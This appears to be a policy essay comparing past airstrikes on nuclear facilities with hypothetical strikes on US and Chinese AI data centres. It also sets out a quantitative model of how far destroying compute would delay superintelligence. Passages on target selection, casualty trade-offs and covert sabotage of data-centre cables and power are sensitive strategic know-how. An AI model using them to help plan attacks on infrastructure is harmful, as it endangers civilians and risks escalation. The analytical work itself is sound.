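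*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) later applied these results to Iran. It judged an attack less likely than press coverage implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with Iran. Iran and Israel attacked each other directly in April and October 2024, and the strikes on Natanz and Fordow followed in 2025. The forecast was wrong, but the sequence fits the underlying theory that a history of open war makes an attack more likely. Iran did not move its enrichment plants closer to or farther from populated areas in those years.

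### Do attacks slow programmes down?

In 2011 Fuhrmann and Kreps published a companion study of whether each of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 had delayed the target's progress towards a bomb. They found evidence that peacetime attacks had caused a fairly modest delay. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important facilities were.

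In their 2012 article, Fuhrmann and Kreps attribute the better results of peacetime attacks partly to how concentrated the targeted programmes were. Iraq and Syria had each put their most important facilities in one place, so Israel could do a lot of damage by destroying a single site. They add that an attack can stigmatise a programme and make foreign suppliers less willing to help. They expected neither advantage against Iran, which had spread its programme over many sites and needed less foreign help. Concentration differs from isolation, since a state can put its whole programme at a single site in a city.

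They also found that attacks worked best when the target was still far from building a bomb. At that stage the attacker has the weakest legal case, and other governments are most likely to condemn the attack.

The finding about peacetime attacks rests on very few cases. The 2012 article counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Osirak and Al Kibar. The effect of the Osirak raid is disputed, so Al Kibar is the only clear case of a peacetime strike delaying a nuclear program.

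Comparing the nuclear programmes that were bombed with those that were not gives only weak evidence that bombing works. China, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea were not bombed and built nuclear weapons, whereas Iraq and Syria never did. But the two programmes that Israel attacked depended on foreign help and a single reactor, and might have failed anyway. China's programme was much larger, and a raid on one plant would have been less likely to stop it. The Gulf War and the Syrian civil war also caused much of the effect that this comparison would attribute to the bombing.

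North Korea shows that a programme can be delayed without an attack. The agreement that ended the 1994 crisis froze work at Yongbyon for eight years, and inspectors verified the freeze. Carter estimated in 2003 that without the freeze North Korea could have had enough plutonium for about 50 bombs. But the agreement collapsed after American officials concluded that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium. North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006 (Washington Examiner, *The time a US president considered bombing a nuclear facility*). In 2017 it declared its nuclear deterrent "complete" (National Committee on North Korea, *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*).

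### Five sites compared

| | Osirak, 1981 | Al Kibar, 2007 | Natanz, 2025 | Fordow, 2025 | Yongbyon, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from people | 17–25 km from Baghdad | 10 km from a town, far from big cities | Sparsely populated countryside | About 20 km from Qom | About 97 km from Pyongyang |
| State of the facility | Reactor not yet started | Reactor nearly ready to start | Enriching uranium | Enriching uranium | Reactor had run for years |
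| Deaths at the site | About 11 | At least 10, perhaps 36 | None known from the US strike | None known | No strike |
| Feared retaliation | Embargo, attack on Dimona | War with Syria and Hezbollah | Missiles on Israeli cities | Attacks on US bases and Gulf shipping | Bombardment of Seoul, invasion |
| Actual response | No military response | Denial, no military response | Missiles that killed 29 people in Israel | One salvo at a US base, after a warning | No strike |
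| Effect on the programme | Disputed, may have sped it up | Probably halted it | Plant wrecked, but much of Iran's 60% uranium probably survived | As at Natanz | Eight-year freeze by agreement, first test in 2006 |

Yongbyon was never bombed, although it was much further from a major city than Osirak or Fordow, which were. It differs from them because planners feared that a strike would bring retaliation against the capital of an ally. The table therefore suggests that isolation can make a strike easier to accept, but matters little when the country attacked can kill large numbers of people somewhere else.

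Five sites are far too few to establish that isolation explains which nuclear sites were attacked. Natanz and Fordow belonged to the same war, so the table covers only four separate decisions, and these differ in every row. They also differ in ways the table leaves out, such as who the attacker was and how close the target was to having a bomb. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability*, a 2026 study of Iran, explains that being close to having a bomb might deter an attack or invite one. Since none of the five sites was inside a city, the table cannot show how much protection a city would have given.

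The cases are also not independent of one another. Ford argues that other governments learned from the 1981 strike on Osirak to harden their nuclear sites or build spare ones. Iran built Fordow inside a mountain for a similar reason, so the Osirak strike helped determine what attackers faced in 2025.

The row on actual responses also has a selection problem. The responses look mild partly because the attackers chose victims and times that they expected would let them escape serious harm, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq during the Iran–Iraq War. The row doesn't include a North Korean response to a strike on Yongbyon because American officials feared that response too much to order the strike.

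## Where does the comparison with AI data centres hold, and where does it fail?

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed them, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have them. This is the most important difference, though not the only one, between those strikes and an attack on either country's data centres.

| | Nuclear sites bombed in 1981, 2007 and 2025 | Largest AI data centres |
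|---|---|---|
| Cost and visibility | Expensive, fixed in place, visible to satellites | The same |
| Number of targets | One main reactor each in Iraq and Syria, three known enrichment plants in Iran | Hundreds of AI-related targets in each leading country |
| What can survive | Expertise and stored uranium | Expertise and copies of any finished model |
| Danger to neighbours | Fallout from a running reactor, toxic gas from a centrifuge plant | Fire, and loss of power or online services |
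| Clear moment of danger | Start-up for a reactor, none for a centrifuge plant | None that rivals have agreed on |
| Civilian use | Limited | Many services may share the machines |
| Victim's nuclear weapons | None | Both leading countries have them |

### A large, expensive target with few people inside

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that developing the most advanced AI takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware. The owner cannot move that hardware when a threat appears. Satellites can also see the building that houses it, as they saw the one at Al Kibar three years before American officials knew it was a reactor.

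Few people work in a running data centre, but building one takes a much larger workforce, so an attack during construction could kill more people than an attack on the finished facility. A reactor is more dangerous to bomb after start-up, which is why Israel bombed Osirak and Al Kibar before they began operating. A planner who wanted to limit deaths at a data centre would instead have a reason to wait until the builders had left.

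Both cases involve a similar fear of running out of time. Begin thought Israel was about to lose its chance to bomb Osirak. A government that was behind in AI might fear something worse. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole access to superintelligence might be able to undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Arnold adds that this fear could reinforce itself, because each side would know the other might attack if it saw a breakthrough coming, and so both would have a reason to strike first.

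### More targets, and models that can be copied

Israel destroyed the most important facility in Iraq's nuclear programme with one raid, and did the same in Syria. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that AI offers far too many targets for this. But Oscar Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that computing power is still very centralised and fairly easy to sabotage. Both can be right, because stopping one training run is much easier than crippling a country's AI industry. However, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer that loses one data centre can move its training to another.

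The number of targets also limits what remote siting can achieve. If an attacker had to hit hundreds of places, many would be near cities, and moving one data centre to the desert would hardly change the death toll. Iran's enrichment plants were outside cities, but the war of June 2025 killed hundreds of people elsewhere.

In all three countries, some uranium survived the bombing. A trained model is much harder to destroy than a stock of uranium, because its weights are a file that the developer can copy elsewhere. An attacker who wants to keep a rival from having a particular model therefore has to act before training ends. After that, bombing can only reduce the number of chips available to run it. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms, better chips and training spread across many sites will eventually make very large data centres unnecessary for progress beyond today's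 frontier.

Copying also gives a rival an alternative to bombing that Israel lacked, since stealing a copy of Iraq's reactor would not have made Israel safer. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and so stay competitive without attacking anything.

### Nothing like going critical

Israeli planners could estimate when each reactor would start and schedule a strike before then. AI development has no comparable start date. Delaney describes how the United States could add computing capacity and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step prompted China to intervene. Mazarr likewise expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and in some fields long before others.

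Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals would recognise one step, when AI systems take over the design of AI. They cite projections that this process would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies.

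Iran's centrifuge plants are a better guide here than the two reactors. Iran enriched uranium towards weapon grade in stages, and Israel attacked although Iran had not visibly decided to build a bomb. Because there was no clear line, Israel relied on its own judgement about when to attack, which is roughly what critics of MAIM fear.

In 1981 and 2007, the danger of fallout gave Israel a reason to strike reactors before they started up. That reason does not apply to AI data centres, which are no more hazardous to their neighbours when running than when idle. A later attack could still harm more civilians if more of them had come to depend on the data centre's services.

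### Machines that civilians also use

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two scholars of arms control, explain in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) why outsiders would find it hard to tell what a data centre is for. Nuclear technology has a narrow niche and recognisable facilities, and inspectors who visit a power plant learn little about the country's conventional forces. The civilian and military uses of AI, by contrast, are so closely mixed that inspectors could not tell them apart without seeing valuable commercial and military secrets.

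An attacker could therefore easily make a mistake. Arnold gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

An attacker would also struggle to justify the strike afterwards. Traces in the ruins of Al Kibar helped inspectors show that Israel had hit a reactor, but inspectors could probably not tell from wrecked chips what their owner had been training.

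Delaney recommends siting data centres in remote places "separate from critical military or civilian infrastructure". A data centre in an empty desert would meet only half of that advice if hospitals relied on its machines. Governments that wanted to limit the harm from an attack would have to train AI far from cities, in data centres that don't also run everyday services.

### When a race to advanced AI makes an attack likelier

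Burdette and Demelash offer the most systematic account of when a state might attack to hold back a rival's AI. They focus on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Import AI quotes the four variables in their framework:

1. the expected shift in the balance of power
2. how well different preventive strategies would work
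3. what those strategies would cost
4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

The pressure to attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages quickly, and think whoever builds it first will stay ahead. If companies and armies adopted AGI slowly, the pressure would be lower because the state that was behind would have time to catch up.

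The third variable includes expected deaths, retaliation, condemnation abroad and the attacker's own losses. Remote siting directly affects only expected deaths. A planner might also choose theft or a cyberattack instead of missiles, accepting more of one of these consequences to reduce another.

Begin thought all four variables favoured the Osirak raid. He expected an Iraqi bomb to threaten Israel's survival, the programme depended on one reactor, Iraq was too busy fighting Iran to retaliate easily, and Saddam was openly hostile. Between the United States and China, it is disputed whether a rival's AI would threaten national survival, the number of targets makes it doubtful that a strike could stop the programme, and retaliation could include nuclear war.

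Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

The nuclear precedents fit the second conclusion well. Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, and it attacked countries that had none. The closest AI equivalent would be a country that already had AGI bombing one that was about to catch up. MAIM is mostly about the opposite situation, in which a country that is behind attacks the leader. The strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran provide little evidence about that.

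Spreading and hardening data centres, as Burdette and Demelash advise, would make an attack less likely to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry, as part of a plan to avoid disaster whichever country leads. Iran tried something similar at Fordow, and it worked until Israel persuaded a stronger ally, the United States, to join the attack. Neither the United States nor China could call on a stronger ally if its own attack fell short.

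### A victim with nuclear weapons

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it is hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Even the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder could be dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile attack on a data centre to be riskier still.

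Nuclear weapons may also weaken the motive for attacking. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons or build a near-perfect defence against them. If he is right, whichever of the United States and China lost the AGI race could still deter the other, so both would have less reason to risk a war over it. Begin, by contrast, did not believe that Israel's own nuclear weapons would keep it safe.

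Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with Fearon about what superintelligence could do to nuclear deterrence, and nobody can test either view in advance. A leader's beliefs would matter more than the truth. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to the same collection, warns that a false belief in a rival's coming advantage could be enough to prompt an attack.

The record of restraint towards nuclear-armed states is strong but not perfect. The Soviet Union held back from bombing China's nuclear facilities in 1969. In June 2025, however, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields there, which Fearon mentions in a footnote. The targets included nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But the two countries had been at full-scale war for more than three years, so Ukraine was not risking peace with Russia.

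A war over something else could also lower the barrier to attacking data centres. Mueller and Delaney both mention a war over Taiwan, in which either side might bomb the other's AI facilities to weaken it. With a war already under way, leaders would worry less about starting one and might pay more attention to how many civilians each strike would kill, so a data centre's isolation could matter more than in peacetime. Isolation could also matter more for data centres in countries without nuclear weapons, such as the Gulf states, where Iran has already attacked some.

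### What isolation could still change

Delaney lists remote siting among the policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. Delaney's reason is that rivals could then sabotage data centres "with less loss of life and lower escalation risk". Between nuclear powers, the lower escalation risk could matter far more than the reduced loss of life from the sabotage itself.

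The formula for expected casualties in the Yongbyon case shows why. Suppose that bombing a remote data centre would kill 50 people and bombing one near a city would kill 1,000. If either attack had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 10 million people, retaliation would add 100,000 expected deaths in both cases. The remote location would reduce total expected deaths by less than 1%. But if the lower death toll also reduced the chance of nuclear war from 1% to 0.8%, the total would fall by about 21%.

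So the argument depends on whether fewer deaths would make a nuclear-armed victim less likely to retaliate. The nuclear precedents only weakly support this, because Iraq and Syria had other strong reasons to hold back, and Iran was already losing to a much stronger opponent when it launched its limited attack on Al Udeid in 2025.

There are also reasons to expect a harsher response. Missiles landing in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the homeland even if they killed nobody. If both governments believed the data centre might determine which country dominated the world, its loss would be a reason to retaliate whatever the death toll. A long-range missile with a conventional warhead could also look like a nuclear one until it landed.

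Mueller describes a policy close to the opposite of remote siting. A state can place likely targets near civilians so that an attack seems more likely to escalate, which makes its threats of retaliation more believable. The kindergarten that Abrams imagined beside the Syrian reactor would have served a similar purpose.

The case for remote siting therefore depends on whether a government wants its data centres to be open to attack. Supporters of MAIM want them to be, because they think a vulnerable project reassures rivals. Mueller accepts that vulnerability can reassure but points out that a state cannot maximise both protection and vulnerability. He adds that deliberately leaving American AI exposed would be hard, because the industry is large, has spare capacity and is mostly privately owned.

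Delaney lists three options for people who would rather see the United States race ahead: hardened data centres, training spread over many sites and a credible commitment to severe retaliation. If China believed the United States would retaliate severely, a data centre's remote location would do little to make an attack safer.

Mueller also doubts that a threat to destroy the attacker's data centres in return would be enough to deter an attack. A country that was losing the race might gladly accept the exchange, because its rival would lose more. Fear of losing its own facilities kept India from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant, but India was not trying to stop a rival that was already ahead.

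Hendrycks and Khoja have two main replies to these objections. They argue that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Rivals would be tempted to attack a bid for superintelligence even without a written doctrine, and agreed steps of escalation would at least make their actions easier to interpret. They also say that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival, because the threat of sabotage would force the rival to spend money on protection and might steer it towards safer methods.

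The first reply is persuasive about the source of the danger, but it does not show that either country could take the most escalatory steps and survive. Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme is weakest for those steps, because Iran could not respond with nuclear weapons. The comparison works better for cyberattacks. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz around 2010 without causing a war, although the plant's distance from cities was not the reason.

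Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will delay AI development by at least six months at about 25%. This is the product of three personal estimates:

- 70% that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless
- 60% that it would then carry out attacks that caused such a delay
- 60% that the United States would back down

These attacks could include hacking, covert sabotage or the assassination of researchers, all of which Delaney considers more likely than missile strikes. A missile attack on a data centre is therefore less likely than the second estimate might suggest.

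### Could a victim deny the attack?

Al Kibar's location helped Assad pretend that nothing important had happened, and his silence made it easier for him to avoid a war. Mueller thinks no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, because US sensors would detect the attack and very few countries could carry it out. But Assad's silence didn't depend on the attacker being anonymous, because he knew who had bombed him and could still hide the loss from his own people.

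An American president could not conceal an attack on a large data centre. Companies announce these sites to investors, local residents watch them being built, and customers may notice when their services stop. China might find it easier to conceal an attack on a secret military facility in a remote region, since it controls its press and could keep people away. Commercial satellites would probably still photograph the damage, and Chinese leaders would need a reason to stay quiet. Assad had one because he had broken his obligations to the IAEA. No treaty forbids China or the United States from training an AI model, so neither would have an offence to hide.

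Smaller attacks are easier to deny. Delaney imagines China covertly hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's connection to the grid. The victim could blame an accident, and might not itself know the truth. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would still work in such cases, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody can identify the saboteur.

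Mueller is more worried about anonymity, since threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. But he notes that attacks small enough to conceal may also have smaller effects. Israel destroyed an entire reactor and still left Syria room for denial. An attacker would find it very hard to destroy a large commercial data centre and leave similar room for denial, however far the site was from a city.

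### What Stokes recommended

Jacob Stokes's proposal for dealing with a Chinese lead in AI comes from CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026. None of the nine recommendations in its executive summary is to bomb China. The closest is to run an exercise exploring when and how Washington might act to keep China from reaching AGI. Others include setting up diplomatic channels on AI with China and preparing to steal or reverse-engineer a Chinese AGI if China gets there first.

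*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) emphasises bombing, although its summary describes a call to begin preparing drills. Stokes does discuss strikes on Chinese data centres, including preventive ones. But according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, his report describes them as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

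Parts of the report also weaken the case for an attack. CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically make either country dominant and finds that China's AI community is less focused on building AGI than Silicon Valley is. It adds that AGI might not arrive at a single, observable moment, which would leave a president unsure when to act.

In 2007, George W. Bush declined to bomb a Syrian reactor that the CIA could not confidently tie to a weapons programme. A future president could face similar uncertainty about a Chinese data centre. Satellites could show that it was enormous, but not what its engineers were running. Spies or hackers might find out, but their evidence would need to be much stronger than what Bush had, because China could do far more harm to the United States than Syria could.

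## How long would destroying compute delay an AI programme?

Nobody has tried to stop an AI programme by bombing its data centres, so the most detailed estimate of the delay comes from a quantitative model published in 2026. In that model, even very large attacks on compute in the United States or China would delay the country's development of superintelligence by roughly one to five years, but would not prevent it.

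### How the model works

To calculate the delay, an analyst first chooses a milestone, such as superintelligence, and estimates how much effective compute a developer would need to reach it. Effective compute is the number of operations a developer's chips can perform, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses those operations. If a new method halves the operations needed for a given result, the same chips provide twice the effective compute.

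The author next projects how much compute each country will have, using a forecast of worldwide growth by Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and data on existing data centres from the research organisation Epoch AI. The author puts China's share of the world's compute at about 14% now, falling to 9% by the time of the attack, assuming that China will lose some access to imported, smuggled and remotely rented chips.

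Another model from the AI Futures Project then estimates software progress from compute. With more compute, researchers can run more experiments, and AI systems can do more of the research themselves. The author removes some of a country's compute from the forecast and runs the calculation again. The delay is how much later the country reaches the milestone than in the original forecast.

| What the attacker destroys | Resulting delay |
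|---|---|
| 50–90% of existing compute, once | Very little |
| Chip production only | Up to nearly ten times as much, if the attack comes early |
| Existing compute and chip production | A similar maximum, but a late attack still achieves something |
| Both, then 90% of new compute every month | The longest |

The author calls the first two scenarios minimal, the third medium and the last maximal. None caused a delay of more than three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence.

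The most surprising result is that destroying even 90% of a country's AI chips would cause little delay. The stock of chips is growing so fast that most of the compute a developer will use in two years does not exist yet. Stopping production therefore removes more compute than destroying installed chips, until the country has nearly all the chips it needs. The late attacks on Iran's centrifuges had a similar limit, because Iran had already done almost all the work of enriching its 60% uranium.

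### A toy example

The length of the delay depends heavily on whether new chips keep arriving, as a simple example shows. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the model. Suppose that a country's installed compute grows 2.5-fold a year and that an attack destroys 90% of it, reducing it from 1 unit to 0.1.

If planned deliveries continue, the country still receives every chip it would have received anyway. After *t* years these new chips add 2.5^t − 1, so the total is:

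0.1 + (2.5^t − 1) = 2.5^t − 0.9

This returns to 1 when 2.5^t = 1.9, which takes ln(1.9)/ln(2.5), or about 0.7 years.

Now suppose growth has to restart from what survives, perhaps because companies buy new chips with the money they earn from old ones. The total after *t* years is then 0.1 × 2.5^t, which returns to 1 after ln(10)/ln(2.5), or about 2.5 years.

Recovering the old level of compute is not the same as reaching the programme's goal. If the goal requires more compute than the country had before the attack, the delay depends on how much more:

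| Compute the goal requires | Delay if deliveries continue | Delay if growth restarts |
|---|---|---|
| The level before the attack | 8 months | 2.5 years |
| The level expected a year later | 4 months | 2.5 years |
| The level expected two years later | Under 2 months | 2.5 years |

In the first case, the missing chips become a smaller and smaller part of the total. Even if the country lost every chip, it would need only nine months to return to its old level, and about five if it lost half. In the second case, the country never catches up with its original schedule.

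The model's scenarios lie between these two cases. A single attack on data centres is closer to the first, while halting chip production moves the result towards the second. An attacker who kept destroying new data centres could slow recovery further, but would have to keep fighting, much as the United States has had to keep threatening Iran since 2025 to stop it from digging out its uranium.

### Would the deliveries continue?

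In the model, the attacked government is determined to press on and willing to pay whatever the original schedule costs. Private investors might be reluctant to put billions of dollars into a building that an enemy had just shown it could destroy, and insurers might refuse to cover it. A government could provide public money instead, but probably not without some delay.

An attack that destroyed buildings and power equipment would also leave replacement chips in warehouses until a new site was ready. That site might have to wait for permits and a grid connection. Such delays are expensive even in peacetime. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled data centre finances and found that getting a data centre powered quickly affects its returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do. It estimated that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500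 million over its life.

A government at war could suspend the permit rules and move AI to the front of the queue, but it could not immediately produce the transformers and turbines. Recovery in the toy example would therefore probably take longer than 0.7 years, even if the chip factories were undamaged.

### Giving the surviving chips to one project

An attacked country can also recover by using its remaining compute differently. In peacetime, companies divide a country's AI chips among themselves and use many of them to serve customers. After an attack, the government could give most of the surviving chips to the leading developer and require it to use them only for AI research. Under the model's assumptions, the leader would receive nine-tenths of the surviving compute and the same share of all later deliveries.

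This almost cancels the delay from the medium scenario. Some of the smaller attacks on chip production speed up the leading project, because it ends up with more compute than it would have had without an attack.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64% of its compute to make its models more capable and 19% to serve customers. If such a company owned 20% of its country's compute, its capabilities research would use 12.8% of the national total.

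If an attack destroys 90% of the country's compute and the company receives nine-tenths of the rest, it has 9% of the old total for research, about 30% less than before. If the attack destroys half, the company has 45%, three and a half times as much as before. On these numbers, the attacker would have to destroy about 86% of the country's compute to leave the leading project with no more compute than it had before.

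After Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq also concentrated its loosely organised nuclear effort and made it a national priority. But it had to spend years developing machines it had never built, whereas a government that took over working data centres could redirect them within months. Concentration would therefore work faster for an AI programme than it did for Iraq, provided that enough chips survived.

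Pooling the surviving chips offsets less of the loss if the government would have taken control of them anyway. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will centralise its compute so that at least one Chinese developer can nearly match the American ones. A project that already had nine-tenths of the country's compute would lose 90% of it in an attack that destroyed 90% of the country's chips, with little compute elsewhere to replace it. The United States has left its chips with competing companies, so it could make up much more of its loss by pooling the chips that survived.

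The reorganisation would also be messy, because the surviving chips would be of different types and in different places, and many would be running services that businesses and the public rely on. Taking them away from paying customers would cut the revenue that helps pay for new chips. In the model, the transfer happens in the same month as the attack, which looks optimistic.

### Know-how survives

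If a data centre were bombed, its owner's researchers would still know how they trained their last model. They could train a similar one with less compute than the first attempt took, because they would not have to repeat the experiments that failed.

The less compute a new model needs, the more this matters. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, gave an unusually detailed account of how its models had improved, in a paper mainly about how companies could agree to slow down, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), he disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Some of the models below that threshold were among the most capable in the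 world at the time.

Suppose an attack destroys 900,000 of a country's million chips, and each of the remaining 100,000 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The country could still train a model requiring 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

The forum user backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the disclosed total includes the later stages of training as well as the first, which makes it more impressive. But a commenter replied that the word "most" in the disclosure doesn't rule out that Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10^26 operations.

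Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his article, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations. He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

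These two statements are compatible. An attack would leave a developer with the methods it had already found but slow its search for new ones. It would therefore hinder further progress more than it would hinder repeating the developer's last success.

A surviving copy of a model would also give the developer a head start. Kaplan compared three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, that were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. On Anthropic's version of a broad capabilities index, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. The gains came almost entirely from later training, which suggests a developer could improve a saved model a good deal without repeating the first stage, though the later training would still use a lot of compute.

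Some of the know-how is stored in files rather than in people's heads. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data had cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The experiments were far smaller than a frontier training run. If the same is true at the frontier, a developer's most valuable asset after an attack might be a backup of its training data.

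### How much would software progress slow down?

Algorithmic progress could make up for much of the lost hardware if it continued. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that AI software was becoming about six times as efficient each year. In the harsher version of the toy example, 10% of the chips survive and their number then grows 2.5-fold a year. With the software gains included, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year and return to its old level in about ten months instead of two and a half years.

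That is too optimistic, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

Speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute falls by 90% and labour stays the same, software progress slows to 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of its former speed. A sixfold annual gain falls to about 1.9-fold. If progress stayed that slow, the country in the toy example would need about a year and a half to recover.

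Even this may understate the damage, because AI systems now do some of the research and run on the same chips. The more a company relies on AI researchers, the more research labour it would lose along with its compute. If AI did all of the research and its labour also fell by 90%, software progress would drop to a tenth of its old speed.

How much companies already depend on AI to do research is disputed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, found most informative from the published report. Tadepalli argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the growth in Anthropic's research compute is counted.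 If so, bombing would slow research partly by removing that extra compute.

Software improvements may also help less when a developer has fewer chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that multiplies the efficiency of a small training run by 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by 4. If the benefit grew by the same factor with each tenfold increase in size, a developer forced to make its largest runs ten times smaller would see the benefit fall from 4 to about 3.1. This would lengthen the delay, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

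### Which way the model errs

Most of the model's assumptions make the delay look shorter than it would probably be.

| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Investors and builders keep to the original schedule | Longer delay |
| The government redirects the surviving chips at once | Longer delay |
| The government would have left the chips with many companies if nobody had attacked | Longer delay |
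| AI sharply accelerates software research | Longer delay |
| Software improvements work equally well on fewer chips | Slightly longer delay |
| The attack affects compute and nothing else | Longer delay |
| The attacker destroys as much as it intends to | Shorter delay |
| The country can use only its own compute | Shorter delay |

The estimate of the delay takes the share of compute destroyed as given, but real attackers miss some targets and do not know about others, as happened in Iraq in 1991. An attacked developer might also rent chips in a friendly country. Either could make a large difference to the delay.

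The delay could also be longer than three years, because an attack large enough to destroy most of a great power's compute would probably start a war. The war could kill researchers, cut off trade and wreck the power grid. The model behind the three-year figure includes none of these effects and applies to a country whose economy and research staff are otherwise unharmed.

Larsen and Dean estimate that if AI companies limited capabilities research to 15% of their compute from January 2027, an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI rapidly improves itself, would be delayed by about a year. The company in their example would have to cut its research compute by about 77% and keep it low. This estimate provides a rough check on the strike model, whose results are broadly in line with it. The two are not fully independent, however, because Dean also produced the strike model's compute forecast.

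### Early and late attacks

In the model, early attacks are more effective because they require fewer targets and because stopping chip production does the most damage while a country still lacks most of the chips it will need. Fuhrmann and Kreps found the same pattern in attacks on nuclear programmes. But early attacks would also be the hardest to justify, because leaders would have the least evidence that the danger is real.

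It may also be hard to tell when the race is near its end. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year. If that is right, an attack can no longer achieve the longest delays in the model. If superintelligence is instead several years further away, an attacker who believed the extrapolation would have started a war for a delay of a few months, because destroying existing compute delays a programme less when its goal is further away.

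The value of the delay also depends on what both countries do with it. An attacker might want time to catch up, or to give researchers longer to make AI safe. But the attacked government would probably move its leading project into protected sites under military control, where foreign governments would know less about it and safety researchers might have less say. Iraq's nuclear programme became much harder to monitor after the 1981 strike for similar reasons. A two-year delay would be worth much less to the attacker if it left the rival more secretive and no longer willing to listen to warnings about the technology.

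## What do the 2026 attacks on Gulf data centres show?

In 2026 Iran bombed data centres in the Gulf states, and the United States and Israel bombed data centres in Tehran. These attacks are the first direct evidence of how countries at war choose such targets and how long the damage lasts. They are an imperfect test of remote siting, because no attacker is known to have been trying to stop a rival's AI project. Iran was retaliating in the war that began on 28 February, and the Gulf sites it hit provided ordinary cloud computing to banks and other businesses.

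### The drone attacks of 1 and 2 March

The first targets belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones, which have separate buildings and power supplies. Software that runs in several zones can keep working if one zone fails.

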